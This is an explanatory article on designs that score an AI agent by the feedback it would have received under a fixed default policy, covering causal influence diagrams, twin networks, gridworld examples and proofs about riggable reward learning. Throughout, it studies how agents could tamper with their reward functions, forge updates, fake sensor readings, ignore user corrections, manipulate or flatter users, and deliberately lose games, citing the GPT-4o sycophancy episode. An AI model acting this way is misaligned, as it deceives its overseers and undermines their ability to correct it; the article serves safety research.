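# Scoring an AI agent by the feedback it would have received under a fixed default policy

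## Why an agent may influence its own feedback, and what a default policy changes

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment and receives a number, its reward, for the results. A policy is the rule that picks the agent's next action from what it has observed so far, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. A programmer can write the reward for chess in a line of code, but nobody knows how to write one for answering questions or filling a social media feed, so developers collect human feedback and fit a reward function to it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) lists preferences, demonstrations and numerical rewards among the forms this feedback can take.

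An agent rewarded through human feedback can get more reward by doing the task better or by changing what the humans report. Since about 2017, a small group of researchers, many of them at DeepMind and the University of Oxford, have worked on designs that remove the incentive to change the reports. Some of these designs score the agent with the feedback people would have given if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Others reward an answer only when nobody reads it.

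### How feedback becomes something to optimise

If developers learn a reward function, freeze it, and only then train an agent on it, the agent cannot alter the function. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study the case where the agent acts while the reward function is still being learned. The agent's actions then affect what people see and feel, their feedback shapes the reward function, and the reward function scores the agent, so feedback becomes an optimisation target. This can happen without malice or foresight, because a training procedure that reinforces whatever raised the score will reinforce manipulation if manipulation raised it.

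The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answers is an everyday example. OpenAI trained an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, partly on these clicks, and began withdrawing it three days after release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. A later explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, adds that the new thumbs-up signal had weakened the main reward signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on another production chatbot, describes a decision not to train directly on predicted thumbs-ups. That chatbot's users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good-night wishes cluster, so the signal favoured flattery.

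Two problems occur together here. Some users like flattery, so the button measures the wrong thing and the model flatters them. But a run of flattering answers may also change a user, so that their later clicks differ from the ones they would otherwise have given. A default policy addresses only the change in the user. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) states explicitly that removing the gain from tampering leaves open how to specify a good reward function.

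In simulation, models can learn through training to exploit feedback they are able to influence. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on simulated user feedback. The models learned to single out manipulable users, even when these made up only 2% of the population.

### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues explain the remedy with a thought experiment. Suppose designers switch on an agent and tell it to maximise the reward that someone wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can open the envelope or question the person who wrote the note, but nothing it does can change what the note said an hour ago.

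Now suppose they tell it to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now. The agent's best plan is to write the note itself and pick a reward that is trivially easy to collect.

The last, odder wording tells the agent to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it gains nothing by doing so, because the note doesn't affect what a person would have written in the agent's absence. Of the three rewards, the agent can affect only the one that will be in the envelope.

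Using the note from an hour ago would be simpler, but that note leaves out any later change in the author's judgement. If the author would have spotted and corrected a mistake twenty minutes after writing it, the counterfactual wording includes the correction. The drawback is that nobody can look up the counterfactual answer. Because the agent was in fact switched on, it has to estimate what the envelope would have contained if it had stayed off. The argument also assumes that the agent properly obeys the instruction, which is a separate problem.

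A default policy is a fixed way of acting that the designers choose and do not optimise. They imagine or measure the feedback a human would have given under this policy, which is called the counterfactual feedback. Everitt and colleagues write the default policy as π-safe. The simplest example is leaving the agent switched off, but a default policy can also involve action. In one of their examples, the agent goes to the user and stays there, which gives the user a chance to correct the reward function. The policy must stay fixed because an agent that could change it would gain by steering it towards convenient feedback.

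Designers have proposed two ways to use a default policy. The first, a counterfactual reward function, is for an agent that acts in the world. It scores the agent's actual behavior with the reward function that human updates would have produced if the agent had followed the default. The second, a counterfactual oracle, is a question-answering system that earns reward only in episodes where a random event, called erasure, has hidden its answer from everyone, so the default is an unread answer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains that whenever the oracle has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability to do so.

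Armstrong and colleagues treat the oracle as a version of the same construction, and the two are similar, but they differ in practice. A counterfactual reward function depends on feedback from a history that never happened, so that feedback has to be inferred, whereas an erased episode does happen and its outcome can be measured.

### Reading a causal influence diagram

Much of the formal work on these designs uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of an agent's decisions, its reward and the variables between them. Squares represent decisions, diamonds represent utility (the quantity the agent maximises), and circles, called chance nodes, represent everything else that can vary. A solid arrow represents possible causal influence, and the arrows never form a loop. A dotted arrow from a variable to a square means the agent knows that variable when it decides.

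*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that picks posts for a user's feed and earns reward for clicks. In the diagram of this example, the square is the choice of posts and the diamond is the clicks. The circles are the user's original opinions, the user's opinions after reading the posts, and the system's model of the user. A dotted arrow runs from the model to the choice of posts. Solid arrows run from the choice of posts to the later opinions and to the clicks, and from the later opinions to the clicks.

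An agent has a control incentive on a variable when it can raise its reward by influencing that variable. Such an incentive is possible if a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to utility, and otherwise there is none. The user's later opinions meet this condition because the posts affect them and they affect clicks. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow leads to them from the posts, so the agent has no control incentive on them.

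Suppose, for illustration, that a user ordinarily clicks on 40% of calm posts and 35% of provocative ones, but that seeing provocative posts repeatedly raises the click rate on them to 50%. A feed rewarded for each click will favor provocative posts. If the feed showed the same provocative posts but the user had the opinions they would have formed after seeing calm ones, the click rate would drop from 50% to 35%. Those 15 points are the part of the reward that comes from changing the user's opinions.

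Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, turn this comparison into a definition. Write $U$ for utility, $X$ for the variable in question and $d$ for an alternative decision. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility when $X$ takes the value it would have had after $d$, while the decision otherwise stays as it was. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy, the agent can meet some situation in which some $d$ gives

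$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U],$$

with both expectations conditional on what the agent observes at that point.

If no path leads from the decision through $X$ to utility, the agent has no incentive to influence $X$. Either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect utility, so the two expectations are equal whatever the model's numerical values.

The proof in the other direction shows only that, given a path, at least one model with that graph has a control incentive. Carey and colleagues construct a model in which every variable along the path copies its predecessor, 0 or 1, so utility equals the decision. The only optimal choice is 1, and if $X$ is given the value it would have had after a 0, the agent loses its whole reward. The actual system may be a different model with the same graph. If the user's clicks did not depend on mood, for example, the path would still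 be in the diagram but the incentive would be zero. A diagram can therefore rule out a control incentive but cannot prove that one is present. It also cannot show how strong an incentive is, and a wrong or missing arrow invalidates the conclusion.

These diagrams also suggest repairs. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the feed for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the arrow from changed opinions to reward, and with the numbers above, the calm posts now score higher, 40 to 35. The repair works only if the predictions describe the user before their opinions changed, for instance because the model learned from posts that people saw one at a time. Carey and colleagues add that an incentive to control a proxy variable can produce much the same behaviour as the incentive the designers removed.

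The definition of a control incentive also leaves out side effects. If the original user had preferred the provocative posts from the start, the repaired feed would still show them, and the user's opinions would shift just as before. The reward would neither encourage nor discourage the shift.

### One particular case, and two copies of the world

What the original user would have clicked on is already a counterfactual question. Such questions are at the top of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) summarises. The bottom rung is association, and the middle rung is intervention, which concerns what happens on average if someone takes an action. A counterfactual concerns how an individual case with a known outcome would have gone had something been different.

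*Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013) uses an example about a party to show why an average is not enough to tell what would have happened on a particular occasion. When Ann goes to a party, Bob goes 90% of the time, and when she stays away, he stays away 90% of the time. Tonight neither is there, and the question is whether Bob would have come if Ann had. If he misses parties because of illness or deadlines, the paper's answer is 90%. (This treats his absence tonight as no evidence of illness; if the same illness would have kept him home either way, the figure is nearer 89%.) But if Bob breaks the pattern only when he is angry with Ann and does the opposite of whatever she does, the answer is 100%. An angry Bob would have come tonight, so his absence shows that he is not angry and would have followed Ann. Sending Ann to many parties would not distinguish the two explanations,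 because Bob would attend 90% of them under either one.

This difficulty is general. For example, the probability that an untreated patient who died would have lived with treatment involves both what happened without treatment and what would have happened with it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that no expression about a single intervention can capture this probability. Calculating it requires knowing the causal mechanism as well as the average outcomes.

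A twin network puts both worlds into one graph. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes building one by first duplicating the causal model, so that one copy represents what happened and the other what would have happened. The copies have the same mechanisms but share only their hidden background causes, which for the party include Bob's health and temper. Observations in the actual copy are evidence about these causes, which then determine the outcome in the counterfactual copy, where we stipulate that Ann is at the party.

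In the envelope example, the shared background is the author and everything else, apart from the agent, that would shape the note. The agent acts in the actual copy, while in the counterfactual copy it stays off and the author writes undisturbed. Everitt and colleagues draw the counterfactual reward function this way, and the reward depends on the actual state of the world and on the reward function from the counterfactual copy. No arrow leads from the agent's actions into that copy, so the path test rules out a control incentive on the counterfactual feedback. Everitt and colleagues also give the oracle a twin network, in which nobody in the counterfactual copy reads the answer.

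The example of Ann and Bob also shows a weakness of the counterfactual reward function. Two accounts of how people arrive at their feedback can fit every average and still give different answers about what a particular person would have said today under the default policy. Everitt and colleagues therefore require mechanisms that the agent can learn and that work the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. The oracle has weaker requirements, because its answers are erased at random before anyone reads them, and averages over those episodes are enough for training.

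### What has to be settled

The choice of default determines whose feedback counts and what those people have experienced before they give it. If the default is to stay switched off, the score leaves out every correction that people would make only after watching the agent work. These designs also require either episodes in which nobody may use the answer, or modelling and computation to estimate a history that did not happen. The agent can still influence people through side effects, proxies or some route that the designers left out of the diagram.

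The evidence includes proofs of which incentives vanish under given assumptions, and calculations that quantify some of the drawbacks. Researchers also use thought experiments to look for influence that the assumptions leave out. To test whether trained agents behave as the proofs predict, they run experiments in small artificial worlds and simulations with users whose preferences can shift.

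## Causal-diagram proofs about the counterfactual reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019, revised 2021) examines what reasons to tamper remain for an agent scored by a counterfactual reward function. The paper distinguishes the intended reward function, which captures the task the user has in mind and which nobody can observe directly, from the implemented reward function, which is the program that computes the reward and which the user can update while the agent is working. An agent that maximizes the implemented reward can do so by changing the program instead of doing the task. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer figures out how to write its own and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum reward.

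### The objective

Write $S_t$ for the state of the world at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ for the reward function implemented at that time, and $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ for the reward it gives that state. A tilde marks the counterfactual version, so $\tilde\Theta_t$ is the reward function that would have been in place at time $t$ under π-safe. An ordinary agent maximises the expected sum of $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$. The counterfactual agent maximises the expected value of

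$$\sum_t R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t).$$

The states $S_t$ are still the actual ones.

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) compares the counterfactual reward function with two simpler objectives. An agent that scores its plans with today's reward function will steal until somebody corrects it if that function doesn't yet penalize stealing, even if the agent knows that people object. An agent that uses the reward function it expects to have later would reject a plan to steal without first being corrected, but it would gain by arranging to receive feedback that approves of the plan.

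The counterfactual objective is a compromise between the two. It also stays the same over time, so the agent's current and later goals don't conflict, which matters for the proof.

### Algorithm 5, step by step

The paper's pseudo-code for this agent, Algorithm 5, compares candidate policies by simulation. The agent needs a model that predicts states and user updates for any given policy and intended reward function. It also needs a prior over intended reward functions, a record of what has happened so far, and π-safe. For each candidate policy π it then does the following:

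1. It simulates the future under π, including the states, its own actions and the updates the user makes.
2. It treats the whole run, past and simulated, as evidence about what the user intends. Bayes' rule gives $P(\theta_* \mid s,\theta,a) \propto P(\theta_*)\,P(s,\theta \mid \theta_*,a)$, where $\theta_*$ is an intended reward function, and the agent draws one $\theta_*$ from this distribution.
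3. It returns to the first state and simulates again with the same $\theta_*$, but with π-safe choosing the actions. The user's updates in this second run are $\tilde\Theta_1,\dots,\tilde\Theta_m$, where $m$ is the last time step.
4. It adds up $R(S_i;\tilde\Theta_i)$ over the future time steps, taking the states from the first simulation and the reward functions from the second.

One pass gives a noisy score, so averaging many passes is better. The agent takes the next action of the policy with the highest score.

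Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the user would ask for diamonds under π-safe and a 40% chance that they would ask for rocks. A policy scores 10 for delivering the mineral the user would ask for and 0 for delivering the other. Now consider a policy that forges an update asking for rocks and then delivers rocks. In step 1, the simulated update is "rocks". The forged update is the same whichever mineral the user would ask for, so the agent learns nothing from it in step 2, and the simulated user in step 3 still asks for rocks only 40% of the time. The policy's expected score is therefore 4, the same as it would be without the forgery, while delivering diamonds has an expected score of 6.

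The second simulation shares only the first state and the intended reward function with the actual history. It resamples anything else about the user that affects their updates, such as a bad mood that day, whereas a full twin network would keep the mood the same. The two methods could therefore give different answers for a user like Bob, whose hidden temper determines what he would have done.

### Three assumptions

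The paper's result about this design, Claim 5, requires the implemented reward function to be private, uninformative about state transitions, and state-based.

Privacy means that the implemented reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption fails if others can inspect the function. An agent negotiating with other agents might rewrite its reward function to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate, and it would gain from their cooperation whatever the counterfactual reward function is.

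A reward function is uninformative about state transitions if knowing it doesn't help the agent predict what its actions will do. Everitt and colleagues note that a user's reaction to a changed reward function might reveal something useful about the environment. Suppose the user knows which ponds have thin ice and adds a penalty whenever the agent heads for one of them. The agent could then provoke updates to learn which ponds to avoid. This looks like the hardest of the three conditions to meet, because people who correct an agent often know things that the agent doesn't.

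A state-based reward function depends on the state of the world, not on what the implemented reward function currently contains. The paper gives no example of what can fail when a reward function isn't state-based, but one is easy to construct. Suppose that under π-safe the user would have added a bonus for running the latest version of the reward program. The counterfactual reward function then depends on the actual program, and the agent can collect the bonus by editing the version number.

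Everitt and colleagues concede that many situations won't fully satisfy these conditions. They think the conditions are worth stating because designers can then judge, case by case, how serious a violation would be.

### Why only information is left

The twin network for a short episode has two actions, $A_1$ and $A_2$. The first action can affect the implemented reward function $\Theta_2$, for example by forging an update. In an ordinary agent's diagram an arrow leads from $\Theta_2$ to the reward $R_2$, so tampering can pay directly. In the twin network that arrow starts from $\tilde\Theta_2$ instead. Privacy rules out an arrow from $\Theta_2$ to later states, and the state-based condition rules out an arrow to any reward. The one remaining route to reward goes through the agent's own next choice, because the agent sees the current reward function before it acts:

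$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

If every path from a variable to utility passes through an agent's own decision, influence over that variable is worth only the information it adds, because the agent can already choose the action $A_2$ directly. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a system that recommends a calorie intake based on a fitness tracker's step count. More physical activity would make the user fitter whatever the system recommended, but the step count matters only through the recommendation. A higher count would therefore not help. Better tracker firmware could, by making the count more accurate.

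The final reward depends on the state $S_3$ and the counterfactual reward function $\tilde\Theta_3$. Observing $\Theta_2$ can't help the agent predict $S_3$, because the reward function is uninformative about transitions. It can help the agent predict $\tilde\Theta_3$, because the user's intentions affect both the updates the user makes and those the user would have made under the default policy. Claim 5 follows from this. It states that the agent's only possible reason to influence the implemented reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. In this short episode, no action follows $\Theta_3$, so the agent has no reason to influence $\Theta_3$.

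The step about simply taking the preferred action assumes that the later agent has the same objective as the earlier one. If the agent adopted each newly installed reward function as its objective, the earlier agent would have a reason to control $\Theta_2$ to control its successor. The counterfactual objective avoids this because it stays the same when the implemented reward function changes.

The argument has a small gap in rigour because the published theorems behind these graph rules cover diagrams with one decision, as Everitt and colleagues state in *Agent Incentives*, and the twin network has two. They mention that several decisions can be reduced to one by fixing the policy for the later ones in advance. That step isn't needed to infer that a decision has no effect on a variable when there is no path from the decision to it.

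Everitt and Hutter also prove a similar result without using paths. They compare two policies that produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities in every environment, but different feedback. An agent with a counterfactual reward function values the two equally. The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian's expected future belief equals its current belief. In the example above, an honest update would raise the agent's confidence in diamonds from 60% to 100% with probability 0.6 and lower it to zero with probability 0.4, which averages 60%. A forged update leaves it at 60%. A fixed plan to deliver diamonds therefore scores 6 either way. The theorem requires identical behaviour, which prevents either policy from using what it learns, so it does not rule out the informational incentive.

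*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention and proves that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome is instrumental to its utility. If the diagram has no path by which changing the reward function could affect the agent's utility, any damage to the reward function must therefore be a side effect.

The agent would benefit most from controlling $\tilde\Theta$, since a generous counterfactual reward function would make high reward easy to get. The 2019 definition of an incentive to intervene would count this, because it requires only that control would be useful. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises that definition for including events the agent cannot feasibly bring about, and the control incentive defined earlier excludes such events. The older definition is still useful as a warning, because in a real system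 $\tilde\Theta$ is an estimate computed by a program, and an agent might find a way to alter that program.

Algorithm 5 scores imagined futures with the current reward program, so an agent gains nothing by planning to overwrite that program later. An agent trained to maximise the program's eventual output lacks this protection. Everitt and Hutter warn that such an agent would have an incentive to hijack the output, which would defeat the precautions taken with feedback. The proof therefore covers agents that plan with an explicit model and doesn't automatically carry over to agents trained by trial and error on a reward signal.

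### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the design with a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The user wants diamonds but no rocks in a goal area, so the intended reward at each time step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks there.

The implemented reward function has two settings, one for each mineral, and each can be $+1$ or $-1$. The agent can flip a setting by stepping onto a tile. A user on the board can correct the settings. The function initially favours rocks, so an agent that follows it does the wrong job until the user corrects the settings.

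The default policy in the paper's example, π-safe, walks to the user and stays there. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent has already explored the board and learned how the user makes updates. The agent can then predict that the user would have changed the reward function to favour diamonds under π-safe, so it collects diamonds without having to visit the user first.

If the agent flips the tiles so that both minerals count as $+1$, then pushes one diamond and one rock into the goal area, the implemented reward function gives 2 points per time step, but the counterfactual reward function gives $1-1=0$. Bringing in the diamond alone scores 1 under the counterfactual function, so flipping the tiles gained the agent nothing and adding the rock lowered its score.

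The same board separates this design from others in the paper:

| What the agent maximises | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Whatever the implemented reward function pays | Changes its own reward function and avoids correction |
| Today's reward function, taking into account that an update would redirect its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks |
| Today's reward function, planning as if it will never change | Leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |
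| The intended reward function, inferred from the user's updates | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
| The counterfactual reward function | Predicts the user's correction and gathers diamonds |

These are deductions about optimal agents. Everitt and colleagues did not train agents to check them, and they describe turning the principles into practical algorithms as an important next step.

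### The incentive to find out

Under Claim 5, the agent still has a reason to seek information. With the earlier numbers, an agent that is 60% sure about diamonds expects 6 points if it acts on its best guess and 10 if it first finds out what the user would have said. It will therefore accept a loss of up to 4 points elsewhere to find out.

Often this is what the designers want, because the agent asks before it acts. But the calculation is the same for a polite question and a forceful interrogation, an example from Everitt and colleagues. The reward function would penalise harming the user only if the user would have written such a penalty under π-safe. A user who has only seen the agent walk over and stand still may never think to forbid interrogations.

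Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts about the environment. The counterfactual construction has this property. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent in such a process can't choose which reward function it ends up with, but can still speed up the learning by undesirable means.

The agent also has reason to ask only about things the user would have mentioned under π-safe, and this limit can be inconvenient. Suppose the agent finds an emerald and doesn't know whether the user would like it. If emeralds would never have come up under the default policy, the user's answer can't affect the counterfactual reward function, so asking is pointless. Everitt and Hutter describe this as a question of relevance: the agent depends on the default policy happening to reach situations where the user gives the feedback it needs. Other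 default policies in the same gridworld would produce different feedback.

### Corrections that the agent ignores

The emerald is a mild case because nobody has told the agent anything. But the agent can also disregard a correction that the user does make. Suppose it pushes a diamond through a vase, and the user, who had never thought about vases, adds a penalty for breaking them. Under π-safe, the agent would have stood next to the user, the vase would have survived, and the user would not have added the penalty. The counterfactual reward function therefore lacks the penalty, and the agent keeps breaking vases.

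The agent has no reason to prevent the user from making the update, and may even learn from it. If the update reveals that the user cares about fragile objects in general, and the user would have said so under π-safe anyway, the agent will take more care with them. But the agent treats the update only as evidence about what would have happened under π-safe, and is not bound by the update itself. This is a serious drawback in a design meant to keep people in charge of the agent's goals.

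As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues propose making the agent indifferent to changes in the learning process. The technique comes from earlier work on agents that people can safely interrupt. At each moment the agent plans as if the current learning process will be permanent, so it has no incentive to prevent or cause a change. The user keeps the counterfactual reward function as long as it works well. If the agent starts to ignore important corrections, the user replaces the learning process with one that returns the implemented reward function as it stands, and the vase penalty takes effect immediately.

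This gives the user a working override, but an agent that is indifferent to changes in its learning process won't protect that process from accidents or from other people. It also won't keep its options open for a change it isn't planning for. Everitt and colleagues describe an indifferent agent that can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. The user wants only a million diamonds, and the agent may know this, but it starts the process because its current reward function rewards every diamond. When the user later corrects the reward function, neither of them can turn the process off. The same thing could happen with the override if the agent starts such a process after the counterfactual reward function goes wrong but before the user switches that function off.

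After the switch, the agent optimizes an implemented reward function that it had no incentive to corrupt, because it never expected to be scored by that function. It may still have damaged the function by accident, so a careful user would check the settings before switching.

### Inferring the intended reward directly

Another way to stop an agent from steering its own reward function is to have it infer the intended reward function and maximise that, using the user's updates only as evidence. This agent has an informational incentive similar to the one in Claim 5. It may also ignore a real correction, in its case because it judges it uninformative.

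The hard part is specifying the likelihood, the formula for how probable each update is under each possible intention. An agent can't learn this formula from data, because the data never include the intention, so the designer has to write it by hand. One common proposal treats the user as approximately rational, more likely to take an action the better it serves their goal. That may be reasonable for a user the agent has left alone, but it doesn't describe updates from a user the agent has manipulated. An agent with the wrong formula may draw the wrong conclusions from corrupted evidence even if it has no incentive to corrupt that evidence.

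The counterfactual agent avoids this problem because it uses the inferred intention only to predict what the user would have written, even though Algorithm 5 also contains a prior over intentions and a model of how updates depend on them. Suppose someone swaps the labels "wants diamonds" and "wants rocks" inside the model but leaves every prediction about updates unchanged. The agent that maximises the inferred intention would now deliver the wrong mineral, while the counterfactual agent would behave as before, because it relies on predicted updates under π-safe, which people can observe, at least in principle, by running π-safe. Everitt and colleagues give this as the main advantage of the counterfactual design, provided that the agent can learn how the user makes updates. Both approaches can require a lot of computation.

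In exchange for this advantage, the counterfactual agent is bound by what the user would have written, including any mistakes. If the user would have forgotten under π-safe to say that rocks are unwelcome, the agent has no reason to keep them out, whereas an agent that correctly inferred the user's intention would keep them out despite the omission.

### Fake diamonds

We have assumed so far that the reward function evaluates the true state of the world. In practice it evaluates sensor readings, and an agent can tamper with those readings without changing the reward function. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

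They also build this problem into a new version of the gridworld, where the agent sees only four squares at a time and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping onto a special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, which stays there as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The plan that earns the most reward is to cover every visible square with a fake diamond and then walk to the goal area.

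A counterfactual reward function does not prevent the agent from filling its camera's view with fake diamonds. Under π-safe, the user would have said that diamonds are good, so the reward function is exactly what the user wanted. But the agent's action affects the reward through the camera, along a path that bypasses the reward function's settings. A view full of fakes can therefore score higher than the board's one real diamond.

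One repair is to make the reward depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, so that it can be withheld from an agent that has visited the tile. A suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but the existence proof uses one that rewards only following that policy. On this board, it would reward one step up, then steps to the right, then stopping, and anyone who could specify that could program the route directly.

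The other repair bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. The agent has seen where the real diamond is before it tapes anything to the lens, and it needs to keep track of the diamond to predict what it will see if the lens clears. A reward function based on these beliefs could tell real diamonds from fake ones, provided that it interprets the beliefs correctly and the agent has no reason to distort its own predictive model. Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent has no such reason if it plans as if its current model will stay in place. They also note that designers can combine belief-based rewards with any of the protections the researchers propose for the reward function.

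*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) suggests capping the reward, a cruder measure for a related design. If a paperclip-making agent can never earn more than $M=5000$ per time step, a generous estimate of what honest production could achieve, then even complete control of the sensor yields a total discounted reward of at most $\sum_t \gamma^t M$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, this limit is 500,000. Tampering takes resources away from making paperclips, so in some cases the cap alone is enough to leave the agent with nothing to gain from it. But if tampering takes few resources and honest production falls well short of the cap, the agent still gains by faking the count.

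## Proofs about when a reward-learning process can be steered

Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that already has a counterfactual reward function. Armstrong and colleagues consider any procedure by which an agent learns its reward function while acting on it, and work out when the agent can steer what it learns. Their proofs use probabilities of histories instead of arrows in a diagram. The proofs also lead to a method for turning any such procedure into one that scores the agent by what it would have learned under a default policy.

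### Learning from a complete history

The agent takes $n$ actions and receives an observation after each one. The full record is called a complete history, $h_n$. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every complete history. Given a complete history, a learning process $\rho$ assigns each reward function a probability $P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$.

This definition is so broad that reading a note in an envelope counts as a learning process even if the agent wrote the note itself. It needs further conditions before it describes learning in the ordinary sense.

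An environment $\mu$ sets the probability of each observation, given everything that has happened so far. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. It starts with a prior $\xi$ over the possible environments and updates it by Bayes' rule.

The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent, the mother or the father, which career to pursue, and adopts the answer. The answer is either "banker" or "doctor". There are four environments, one for each pair of answers the parents might give. Becoming a banker is the easier goal, so the banker reward function $R_B$ pays 10 and the doctor reward function $R_D$ pays 1. The child's score is

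$$\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R(h_n),$$

the reward according to whichever function the child ends up with. A child who maximises this score would rather hear "banker".

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable

Reward functions can be averaged like numbers. An agent that is torn equally between $R_B$ and $R_D$ behaves like an agent with the single reward function $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$. Write $e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R$ for this average after a complete history. A process is unriggable if, from every partial history $h_m$, the expected result

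$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. The agent may still learn a great deal, but it can't choose the direction in which its expected reward function moves.

Uninfluenceable is a stronger condition. It requires a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the environment alone, such that for every reward function and complete history

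$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi).$$

The environment settles the reward function, and the agent's history is only evidence about which environment it is in.

Whether the child's process meets these conditions depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
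|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and both answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree on a career, their answer is already settled before the child asks either one. But if the child knows that they disagree, it chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask.

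Under the middle prior, the odds are even whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because no suitable $\eta$ exists. If the mother answers "banker", the child becomes certain of $R_B$, although the father could still have given either answer. So $\eta$ would have to assign $R_B$ to both remaining environments, including the one where the father would say "doctor". But a child who asks the father in that same environment becomes certain of $R_D$, so $\eta$ would also have to assign $R_D$ to it, which is a contradiction. When the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the career.

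Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reason is the fact about Bayesian beliefs that Everitt and Hutter also used: for any policy, the agent's expected future belief equals its current one, so

$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)=P(\mu\mid h_m,\xi).$$

Averaging the definition of uninfluenceable over future histories therefore gives $\sum_\mu P(\mu\mid h_m,\xi)\,P(R\mid\eta,\mu)$, and the policy has dropped out.

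### Throwing a chess game

The converse fails, and Armstrong and colleagues use a chess game to show that the difference matters. A coin flip decides both the agent's side and its reward function. On heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins, and on tails, it plays black and gets 1 if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions without changing the sides.

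Each reward function has probability 1/2 whether or not the agent makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent plays white when it is rewarded for a black win, and vice versa, so it only has to lose on purpose, which is much easier than winning. It therefore deliberately loses every game, although the designers wanted it to play chess well.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, had found the same weakness with a thought experiment called Cake or Death. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can produce either three units of one or one unit of the other, and it will learn which is easier before it acts. If it remains undecided about its values, it will produce three units of the easier one and expect a value of $0.5\times3=1.5$. Now suppose it knows that asking a reliable source would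 reveal that the harder goal is the right one. After asking, it would produce one unit of that and expect a value of 1. It therefore avoids asking, even though asking would have left cake and death equally likely on average.

In both cases the agent changes which reward function goes with which circumstances, without changing the overall probability of each reward function. Armstrong proposed requiring that no action change the expected probability of a goal given any fact, such as the fact that cakes are easy. The chess game breaks this rule because the swap changes the probability of white's reward function given heads from 1 to 0. Armstrong conceded that the rule might be too strong to be useful. Rohin Shah gives a more everyday example in the Alignment Newsletter. A student could manipulate a teacher into setting early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects, without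 changing the overall mix of deadlines.

An agent can also exploit an unriggable process by speeding it up. In an example from *Rigged reward learning*, a household robot expects its owner to arrive in an hour and set its switch to either tidying or cooking, with equal odds. If the robot sets the switch itself at random now, the odds stay the same and it gains an hour of work, but the owner no longer gets to decide.

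### Making an unriggable process uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly over a larger set of environments, that matches it in the probability of every observation and in the average reward function after every complete history. Any given policy has the same expected score under both processes, so the same behaviour is optimal under both.

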